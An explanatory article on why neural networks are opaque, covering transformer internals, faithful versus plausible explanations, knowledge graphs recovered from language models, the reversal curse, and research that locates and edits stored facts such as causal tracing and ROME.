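# The opacity of knowledge in neural networks, and why models struggle to explain their answers

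## What it means for a neural network to be opaque

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program sets the weights automatically. It starts them at random values, runs the network on examples, and repeatedly adjusts every weight a little to make the output less wrong. A large language model is a neural network trained this way on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." For example, a trained model can name capitals and translate Latin, though no programmer wrote in any capitals or Latin verbs.

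Researchers call a network opaque when people cannot tell why it produces the outputs it does. Many networks are opaque even though their weights are public. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its 93-layer model Kimi K3. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) lists this as the largest release of its kind up to then. Anyone with enough disk space can download the file and print any number in it, but nobody can tell from reading those numbers what the model knows about France or why it gave a particular answer about France.

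### One question on its way through a transformer

Most language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose weights became public in April 2026, is a mid-sized example. It has 30.7 billion weights, according to NVIDIA's *gemma 4 31b it* (2026), and 60 layers, according to the specification site ApX. Suppose someone asks it "What is the capital of France?" and it replies "Paris".

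A program called the tokenizer first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma's vocabulary has 262,144 entries. This question becomes about seven tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark, not counting the markers that a chat system adds. Each token is an index into the vocabulary, which the model uses to look up a row of its embedding matrix, a vector of 5,376 numbers. At this stage, "France" has the same vector it would have in any other sentence.

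The vector then becomes the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector that each token position carries up through the layers. Every layer takes the stream as input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the whole layer is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

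$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, which moves information between positions. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Gemma). As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, a head working at position $i$ scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the scores into proportions $a_{i,j}$ that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors it finds there:

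$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j W_{OV}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is one of that head's weight matrices. The model computes its next token from the stream at the last position, so information about "France" and "capital" has to reach that position from earlier in the sentence, and attention is the only part of the design that can move it there.

$\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on each position separately. In Gemma each MLP layer has 21,504 neurons. A neuron $u$ multiplies the incoming vector by its own list of input weights, passes the total through a simple nonlinear function $g$, and gets one number, its activation. It then adds its own output vector to the stream, scaled by that number:

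$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u.$$

Many current models use a more elaborate, gated version of this formula. Whether each neuron stands for one nameable thing is a separate, difficult question.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score for each of the 262,144 vocabulary entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

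Some 2026 models have a more complicated structure. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash keep four parallel residual streams and mix them at every layer. Layers in Kimi K3 can also draw directly on the streams of earlier layers. These designs make the computation harder to track, but a person who has the weights can still compute every number in it.

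### Weights, activations and where a fact is

This walk-through involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the contents of the matrices. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every input. The activations are the temporary numbers that the model computes for each input: the vectors in the residual stream, the outputs of the neurons, and the proportions $a_{i,j}$, which the literature confusingly calls "attention weights". For the seven tokens of the France question, Gemma's neurons alone produce about nine million activations.

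A neural network stores knowledge in its weights. If a model is asked for the capital of France, the link between France and Paris has to come from the weights, because the word "Paris" doesn't appear in the question. Processing happens in the activations, which can also hold a fact briefly. If a prompt states that a meeting has moved to Thursday and then asks when the meeting is, the answer has to come through the activations, because the weights contain nothing about that meeting.

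A knowledge graph would store the fact about France as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Paris, capital of, France). Anyone can look up, correct or delete that line without changing the rest of the graph, unless engineers have converted the graph into vectors. Gemma's weights have no such line. Google's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 30.7 billion weights, which would take about 970 years to read aloud at one per second. The card describes the model as dense, which means that nearly all of those weights take part in producing every token, including "Paris".

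### Which property makes a network opaque

A network's size is one possible source of its opacity, but there are others. Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among researchers in explainable AI that opacity is a by-product of the networks' inner complexity and their sub-symbolic nature, meaning that they compute with numbers instead of with symbols that stand for things. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines possible sources like these one at a time.

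Søgaard defines two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives output $y$ for input $x$. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its weights. A doctor can explain a cancer diagnosis in two corresponding ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

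Søgaard tests each candidate property by adding it to a model that everyone agrees is transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. One starting model is a small decision tree, a set of nested if-then rules (if the object is red, then if it is a cylinder, output 1, and so on). The other is a small Naive Bayes classifier, which gives each feature of the input a probability estimated from counts in the training data and combines the probabilities as though the features were independent.

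| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Very many weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Computes with continuous values | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The output is not a simple weighted sum of the inputs | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Relies on internal variables with no assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Learns from small batches of data in a particular order | No | Yes, unless every order leads to the same model |

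Continuity and nonlinearity do not explain opacity, because Naive Bayes is continuous and decision trees are nonlinear, yet people can understand both. Instrumentality is harder to rule out. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), a paper in the philosophy of science, raises the worry that individual weights may be "semantically meaningless". Søgaard compares a hidden unit with a quantity like mass, which can serve as shorthand for volume times density. A small decision tree that includes such a compound variable stays readable. A compound becomes hard to grasp only when it combines too many inputs in too complicated a way, and Søgaard counts that as a matter of size too.

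The argument that size can make a model opaque uses film reviews as an example. A Naive Bayes model might rate a short review as positive because four positive words outweigh two negative ones. For a review twice as long, the reason is that eight words outweigh four. As reviews get longer, the reasons eventually become too many for anyone to hold in mind, even though the model works the same way. Each weight is still a simple statistic that a person could work out from the training data, so size alone does not produce training-opacity.

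Incremental training makes a network's history hard to trace, even if the network has only two weights. Each weight is the product of thousands or millions of small updates, the result can depend on their order, and developers often keep no record of that order. Inference-opacity, however, does not depend on history. A random starting state could, though it is extremely unlikely, match a trained network weight for weight, and the two would be equally hard to read.

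Søgaard arrives at what the paper calls a bold empirical hypothesis, that no small models are inference-opaque. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI safety theory, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of difficult cases for this hypothesis. It consists of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For a network with 10 weights, ARC's researchers calculated from the weights alone that it should fail about once in 13,000 tries, very close to the error rate they measured. They mostly understand one with 32 weights. The next one they studied in depth has 432 weights and 16 neurons and is right 95.3% of the time on sequences of ten numbers. They found neurons in it that keep track of the largest number so far, but most of the other neurons had dense connections that they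 could not interpret.

ARC's standard for understanding is much stricter than Søgaard's. "Full understanding" for ARC means deducing how accurate the network is from its structure, without relying on more unexplained coincidences than training had to produce. A looser account of the 432-weight network might satisfy Søgaard's definition, but the case still gives some reason to doubt the hypothesis. A Naive Bayes model with 432 weights is a table that fits on a few pages, and each entry makes sense by itself. Replying that 432 weights is too many to count as small would push "small" towards meaning "small enough to understand", which would make the hypothesis true by definition. The way weights depend on one another probably matters as well as their number. Søgaard partly concedes this, noting that the interdependencies in dense networks add to their complexity. The claim that size is enough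 to make a network opaque still stands, but the suggestion that nothing else is enough looks doubtful.

### Lack of access and lack of understanding

People often call neural networks "black boxes", a phrase that combines two complaints. *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post, separates them. The first is that the inside of the network is hidden, and the second is that people who can see inside cannot yet fully understand what they see.

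The first complaint is true of closed models, which people can use only through a chat window or a programming interface. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that accepts text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. The procedure may include several language models and extra processing before and after them, so an outsider cannot be sure that a single network produced the answer. Outsiders also lack basic facts, such as a model's size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates the sizes of 21 closed models from how much well-known text they have memorised, but gives only lower bounds. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4 was 405 billion weights, which may reflect the comparison set more than the model, because the set had no larger open model of the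 right type.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, the tokenizer, the architecture and enough code to run it, so anyone can recompute every activation behind an answer. But someone who has only the weights of Gemma cannot trace them back to the text used to train them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the term "open-source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, as the Allen Institute for AI does with its OLMo family.

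The second complaint remains even when all the files are public, and it applies equally to the companies that run closed models, since they have full access to their own weights. Søgaard notes that everything a network computes "could, in theory, be printed out", and contrasts this with a doctor who has by chance seen sleep apnea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. If the eyebrows sway the next diagnosis, the doctor may not know it, and no investigator can inspect the computation behind it. A network's computation can be inspected, but it involves more numbers than anyone can take in. Henry compares this to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

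Access to a model's internals is still useful. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can behave identically on every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a brittle shortcut. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which is which.

### Three things that people call an explanation

Suppose someone asks why Gemma said "Paris". A researcher at Google could try to explain the mechanism by identifying which attention heads carried information from "France" to the last position, which neurons then responded, and how the answer changes when the researcher switches them off. The developers know the architecture and the training procedure, but they have to discover the mechanism by experiment, as would anyone else with the weights.

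The user could also ask the model why it answered "Paris". The model would generate an explanation one token at a time, through the same 60 layers that produced the answer. The explanation might be that Paris has long been the seat of the French government, which is a decent reason to believe the answer but doesn't describe what happened in the layers.

An explanation from a researcher, a model or anyone else can satisfy the listener without describing how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, supply the standard vocabulary for this distinction. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the process that led to the output. One of their examples is a system that learns from reasons people wrote and then writes out reasons for its own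 decisions. Such training encourages plausible explanations but does not guarantee faithful ones. They also consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't spot unfaithful explanations by reading them carefully, because anyone who knew the model well enough to check an explanation would not need it. Testing whether explanations make people better at their jobs doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions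 would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer.

Explanations probably can't be perfectly faithful, because one short enough to follow has to leave things out. Søgaard compares shortening an explanation to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page and then on half a page. Some methods can remove 95% of a network's weights with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000, far too many to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of input.

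## Knowledge graphs, their vector form, and graphs recovered from models

A program that answers questions from a knowledge graph can explain its answers faithfully, because the graph stores each fact as a separate entry. For example, a graph might hold four triples: (Paris, capital of, France), (Lyon, located in, France), (France, member of, Eurozone) and (Berlin, capital of, Germany). The program can find the capital of France by looking for a triple that ends in "capital of, France". It can also follow the same edge from Paris to France. If someone asks whether Paris is the capital of a Eurozone country, the program combines two triples and can print both as its complete reason. Deleting (France, member of, Eurozone) removes that answer and leaves the other three facts unchanged.

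Large graphs work the same way. Wikidata, a public graph that volunteers edit, has about 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*). Even a graph of that size has gaps, and a lookup for a missing fact returns nothing.

### The graph as vectors

Link prediction tries to fill these gaps by guessing missing edges from the existing ones. Many methods do this by learning an embedding, a vector that stands for an entity or a relation. TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, is one of the simplest. It looks for vectors such that, for every true triple,

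$$\text{subject} + \text{relation} \approx \text{object}.$$

Training shrinks the distance $\lVert s + r - o \rVert$ for triples in the graph and increases it for false triples, which the program makes by swapping in a wrong entity.

Suppose training in two dimensions has put Paris at (1, 3) and France at (3, 2), and has given "capital of" the vector (2, −1). Then

$$(1, 3) + (2, -1) = (3, 2),$$

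which is exactly where France is. If Germany is at (2, 0), it lies $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ away from that point, so the system ranks France first. And if Berlin is at (0, 1), the same relation vector takes it to (2, 0), so the system would predict that Berlin is the capital of Germany even if that triple were missing.

It's tempting to ask what the 1 in Paris's vector means. To see why it has no fixed meaning, rotate everything by 90 degrees. Paris moves to (−3, 1), "capital of" becomes (1, 2) and France moves to (−2, 3). The sum still works:

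$$(-3, 1) + (1, 2) = (-2, 3).$$

Germany moves to (0, 2), which is still $\sqrt{5}$ from France. In general, for any rotation $R$,

$$\lVert Rs + Rr - Ro \rVert = \lVert R(s + r - o) \rVert = \lVert s + r - o \rVert,$$

so the two systems make identical predictions although Paris's first coordinate is 1 in one and −3 in the other. The information is in how the vectors lie relative to one another. This argument doesn't carry over directly to the neurons of a transformer, because an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a rotation would change the result.

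After the conversion, one can still follow an edge in either direction, since subtracting the "capital of" vector from the France vector gives Paris. But the vectors no longer record which triples someone entered and which the system only rates as likely, because every possible triple now has a distance. There is also no separate entry to delete for each fact. Paris has one vector for all the facts about it, so moving that vector to break its link with France would disturb the other facts.

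The vector form can also introduce errors that a graph would not contain. If A is married to B, then B is married to A, so TransE needs both $a + r = b$ and $b + r = a$. Adding the two equations gives $2r = 0$, so both spouses must have the same vector. Later embedding methods use other formulas to avoid this problem, but they still spread each fact over vectors that many facts share.

Language models may do something similar. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial facts. They found that each subject's vector was approximately a sum of vectors for all its attributes, and that the MLP selected the attribute being asked about.

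### Explaining a predicted link

In Søgaard's terms, TransE's main problem is training-opacity. Its prediction takes only one addition and a distance, but a user can't learn from the distance why training put the vectors where they are. Methods for explaining link predictions therefore usually refer back to the graph. Kelpie, a method from 2022, searches the training triples about an entity for a small set whose removal would change the prediction. A researcher can test the explanation by deleting those triples, retraining the system and seeing whether the prediction changes. Like a graph lookup, Kelpie gives the user triples to inspect, but they are evidence about what influenced training, not steps that the system went through.

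LP-DIXIT, an evaluation method from 2025, measures whether an explanation makes the system's prediction easier to guess, using a language model in place of a human user. This is a reasonable test of usefulness but not of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation showed.

### Asking a language model for its graph

Other researchers have tried the opposite, extracting a graph from a language model. The first attempts used existing triples. LAMA, a benchmark from 2019, turned known facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checked whether a model supplied the missing word. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a test like this can't reveal knowledge its designers didn't think to ask about.

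In 2023, Cohen and colleagues took a more open-ended approach in *Crawling the internal knowledge-base of language models*. Starting from one entity, their program asked the model which relations applied to it and then asked for the object of each relation. It went only two steps from that entity and produced about 70 triples on average.

GPTKB, a project based mainly at TU Dresden, scaled this up. Its program prompts a model for all the triples it can produce about a starting entity. It then uses a model to sort the triples' objects into named entities and plain values such as dates, and repeats the process for each new entity. The first run started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush.

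| Graph | Model questioned | Triples | Entities | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 |
| GPTKB v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | over $14,000 |
| GPTKB 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 |

The first two versions identified entities by name alone, so they could merge the city of Munich with the film *Munich* and treat "New York City" and "The Big Apple" as separate entities. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes version 2.0, which gives each entity an identifier and a short description. Before adding a new entity, the program has a model check whether it matches any of the most similar existing ones. Using identifiers instead of names reduces the number of Eurozone members in the graph from 365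 to 30, though the true number is 21.

The result has many of the conveniences of an ordinary knowledge graph. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) presents a web interface where a user can look up Budapest, follow its links, count all the films, or see which triple led the program to treat "The Big Apple" as New York. But users can trace a fact only as far as the model's output, because the graph cites no outside evidence and doesn't show which weights or activations produced the fact. Deleting a triple from the graph would also leave GPT-5.1 unchanged.

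### How good the recovered graphs are

Ghosh and colleagues audited GPTKB v1.5 by sampling triples from each layer of the crawl and having a language model check them against web search results. The model rated 75% of them as true. For GPTKB 2.0, human judges rated 94.5% of 200 triples as true, and a language model with web search rated 92.8% of 1,000 triples as true.

Much of the apparent improvement may come from how the triples were judged. When Hu and colleagues hid the entity descriptions from their automatic judge, the share of triples judged true fell from 92.8% to 80%. A triple about "John Stewart" is hard to check without a description of which John Stewart it concerns. The two audits also used different judges, so their results don't show how much more accurate the newer graph is.

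The older graph was often inconsistent. Only 16% of its spouse facts and 23% of its sibling facts appeared in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing direction of 100 spouse facts. It named the right person 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time, and made up an answer in the rest. In an ordinary knowledge graph, one rule making marriage symmetric would fill in every missing reverse edge.

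Repeating a crawl produces a different graph. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small crawls with GPT-4.1-mini on three topics, ten times each with the same settings. The number of entities was fairly stable, but only about a third of all the names found in two runs on ancient Babylon appeared in both. For companies in the German DAX 40 share index, about half did. Some mismatches were different names for the same thing, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk". Counting close matches in meaning raised the agreement to between 58% and 69%. Agreement was higher for well-known entities.

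The language of the questions also affects how long a crawl runs and how many facts it produces. Giordano and Razniewski's Babylon crawls in Italian, German and French were still running after 96 hours, while the English ones finished in about three. One problem was that the crawls kept producing near-synonyms, such as "government of Elam" followed by "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". In *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026), Gemma 4 26B produced 63,900 facts about San Francisco in Spanish but 51,200 in English.

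*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced GPTKB, calls the method's results a lower bound on what a model knows, since better prompts might bring out more. A recovered graph can indeed leave out things the model knows, but it can also include things the model doesn't know. If the model makes up a spouse in response to a question, the program adds a triple that the model may never have learned. The graph is therefore best understood as a large, organised sample of the model's answers. How closely it matches the knowledge in the weights depends on how reliably questions bring that knowledge out.

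### Wording and direction

A model's knowledge of a fact can be tied to one wording. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, trained two small models on biographies of invented people. When each person had one biography, the models produced the correct first token of an answer about 96% of the time in the wording they had seen, but only 14% to 15% of the time in new wordings. Training on five differently worded biographies per person raised first-token accuracy on new wordings to about 95%.

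Large models have usually seen well-known facts in many wordings, which may be why the effect is hard to find in them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They compared questions worded closely to the source text with more natural versions and found no significant difference in any of 104 tests. These tests compared overall scores, so rewording a particular question could still change its answer.

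The direction in which a fact is stated makes a clearer difference. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer questions that require "B is A". In their main experiment, they trained GPT-3 on short statements about fictional people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When the statements put the description first, as in this example, the model gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. When the statements put the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

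They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

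"A is B" is a loose shorthand for the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it more carefully as a model's failure to get from B back to A through the inverse relation $R^{-1}$ after learning that A stands in relation $R$ to B. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is the child of", so swapping the names alone would make a false statement. The failure concerns facts held in the weights, and a model can easily work out the reverse if "A is B" appears in the prompt.

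Newer models do better. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when the question reversed it. The gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when the model could reason before answering. These are real facts, which the training data may state in both orders, so the improvement doesn't show that models now learn the reverse of a fact from seeing it in one order.

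Reverse questions are no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form, so Calderon and colleagues suggest that models store the link in both directions but have trouble recalling it.

 

However, success on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence for this. The options include the right answer, so a model could check each one by recalling facts in the direction it learned them. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is an option, the model only has to recall where Oasis first played.

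Changing the training can also help a model answer reversed questions without producing one fact that works both ways. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training that hides some words and makes the model fill them in. This raised accuracy on reversed facts about fictional celebrities from near zero to 45% in Gemma 3 4B, but the gain vanished if the training never hid the name the reversed question asks for. The activations for a fact and its reverse stayed far apart, and a simple classifier couldn't distinguish that pair from two unrelated facts. The researchers conclude that the model probably stores two separate entries, though they tested only small models and can't rule out a more complicated link between the two.

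### Facts that surface after reasoning

Models can store facts in their weights that they fail to recall when asked directly. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if a model can complete the Wikipedia passage it came from, or answer a question placed after the start of that passage. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning, they couldn't reliably recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when questions were reworded or reversed. The passage might sometimes help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

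Many of the missing facts appear if the model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This is surprising, because a question like "Who was the 10th King of Nepal?" doesn't seem to need reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why it helps, using three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and checked whether any was correct. Reasoning raised the rate of finding a correct answer for all three models, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

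Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less. On the same questions, accuracy rose with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens, then fell, and it never reached the level achieved with real reasoning.

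The content of the reasoning accounts for much of the rest. Gemini named the wrong person as the 10th King of Nepal without reasoning, but when allowed to reason, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer from the list and put the remainder in the prompt with reasoning switched off. Gemini again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Recalling related facts makes the wanted one easier to produce, an effect the researchers call factual priming.

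*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models do not reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that further training can improve their recall.

A program that recovers a graph by asking direct questions will therefore miss some of what the model has stored. Letting the model reason first would probably bring out more, but false facts in the reasoning could lead to wrong answers. On the harder question set, Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Question difficulty explains part of this gap, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question.

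## How a transformer stores and recalls a fact

Questioning a model can reveal much of what it has stored, but not how its weights supply a fact. Researchers who look for the weights behind a fact usually start with the MLP layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a standard transformer.

### MLP layers as keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that an MLP layer works like a soft kind of memory. They call a neuron's input weights its key, $k_i$, and its output vector its value, $v_i$. In these terms, the formula for an MLP layer becomes

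$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

The better the incoming vector $x$ matches a key, the more of that neuron's value the layer adds to the residual stream. Geva and colleagues collected the texts that most strongly activated a sample of keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Human readers found at least one recurring pattern for each key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface patterns, such as a particular last word, while keys in the upper layers mostly responded to topics, such as television shows.

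The word "memory" is misleading because the layer doesn't find the right entry and return it, as a knowledge graph does. A layer with two neurons shows the difference. Suppose the France question reaches the layer as $x = (1, 2)$, and $f$ keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be three numbers that raise the scores of the words Paris, Lyon and Rome.

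| | Key | Activation | Value (Paris, Lyon, Rome) | Activation × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 1 | (1, 1) | 3 | (2, 3, 0) | (6, 9, 0) |
| Neuron 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 3) | (4, 0, 6) |
| Output of the layer | | | | (10, 9, 6) |

Neuron 1 raises the scores of French cities, Lyon's most of all, and neuron 2 raises the scores of capitals, Rome's most of all. Paris gets the highest total because both neurons raise its score. A true lookup would return only the value of the best-matching key, which is neuron 1's, so the answer would be Lyon.

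Switching off neuron 1 changes the answer to Rome, and switching off neuron 2 changes it to Lyon. The layer needs both neurons for this fact, though Paris isn't the top word of either. Geva and colleagues found similar behaviour in real layers. In every layer they studied, for at least 68% of inputs, the top word of the layer's output was not the top word of any single neuron.

A knowledge graph returns nothing for a fact it lacks, but an MLP layer adds some mixture of values for almost any vector, including one that represents a country that doesn't exist.

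### From a name to an answer

An MLP layer works on one position at a time, so it can't answer a question by itself. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) describes how the parts of a transformer work together. The prompt "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" illustrates this account.

In the early layers, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and the MLP layers add information about Merkel to the residual stream there. Attention only carries information forward from earlier tokens, so nothing at this position depends on the later words "mother tongue". The layers therefore can't select the one fact needed to complete the prompt, and instead add many attributes at once, which might include German, chancellor and physics. Geva and colleagues call this step enrichment.

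Attention also carries information about the relation, "mother tongue", to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In later layers, attention heads at that position use the relation to extract the matching attribute from Merkel's position, and the model outputs "German".

The evidence came from blocking parts of the computation. Cutting the attention link from the relation words to the last position lowered the probability of the right answer most when the cut was in earlier layers. For the link from the subject to the last position, cuts in later layers lowered it most. Switching off the early MLP layers at the subject's position removed many of the attributes that would otherwise have appeared there.

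The stages are less clearly separated in other prompts. In "What is the capital of France?", the relation comes before the subject, so it is available at the position of "France" from the start. Even when the subject comes first, some enrichment and extraction can occur at the relation words and the last position, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026).

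### Causal tracing

A year before the three-stage account, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng and colleagues, introduced causal tracing, a method for finding the layers that matter for recalling a fact. Suppose the model correctly continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations from this clean run. They then run the prompt again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely. Finally, they repeat the noisy run but restore one vector from the clean run, at one position and one layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

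Repeating this for every position and layer shows how much each vector helps to recover the right answer. Across about a thousand facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 of those points. MLP layers contributed much more than attention at that position, and Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about the subject.

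The map shows where a vector carries enough information to recover the answer, but not which weights put the information there. A vector restored at layer 15 already includes everything the earlier layers added.

### Rewriting a fact

Meng and colleagues tested their conclusion by changing facts stored in a model. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), could make a model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by altering one matrix in one MLP layer. This matrix, $W$, holds the output vectors of all the layer's neurons. ROME treats $W$ as a memory too, but with a different kind of key, the whole pattern of neuron activations, $k_*$, that the subject causes in the layer.

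The program first finds $k_*$ by averaging the pattern at the subject's last token over several contexts. It then searches for an output vector, $v_*$, that would make the model give the new answer. Last, it changes the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top} C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ records which activation patterns are common in ordinary text, and the formula uses it to disturb those patterns as little as possible. The change has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers.

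The two-neuron layer can show what this does if $C$ is left out. Suppose someone wants the layer to answer the France question with Rome. The question activates the neurons at (3, 2), and the output is (10, 9, 6). Raising Rome's score from 6 to 19 means adding 13, which happens to equal $3^2 + 2^2$, so the formula adds 3 to neuron 1's value for Rome and 2 to neuron 2's. The neurons' values become (2, 3, 3) and (2, 0, 5). Rome now scores $3 \times 3 + 2 \times 5 = 19$, and the scores of Paris and Lyon stay the same.

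But other inputs also activate these neurons. Before the edit, an input that activates each of them at 1 produced (4, 3, 3), which favours Paris. After the edit, it produces (4, 3, 8), which favours Rome. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so the patterns for different subjects overlap much less, but the edit still affects any pattern that overlaps with $k_*$.

Edits to real models have had side effects of this kind. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model edited to place the Louvre in Rome could complete a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with "Rome" if the prompt mentioned the Louvre first.

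Edits can also change too little. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that the editing methods of the time often failed to update them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

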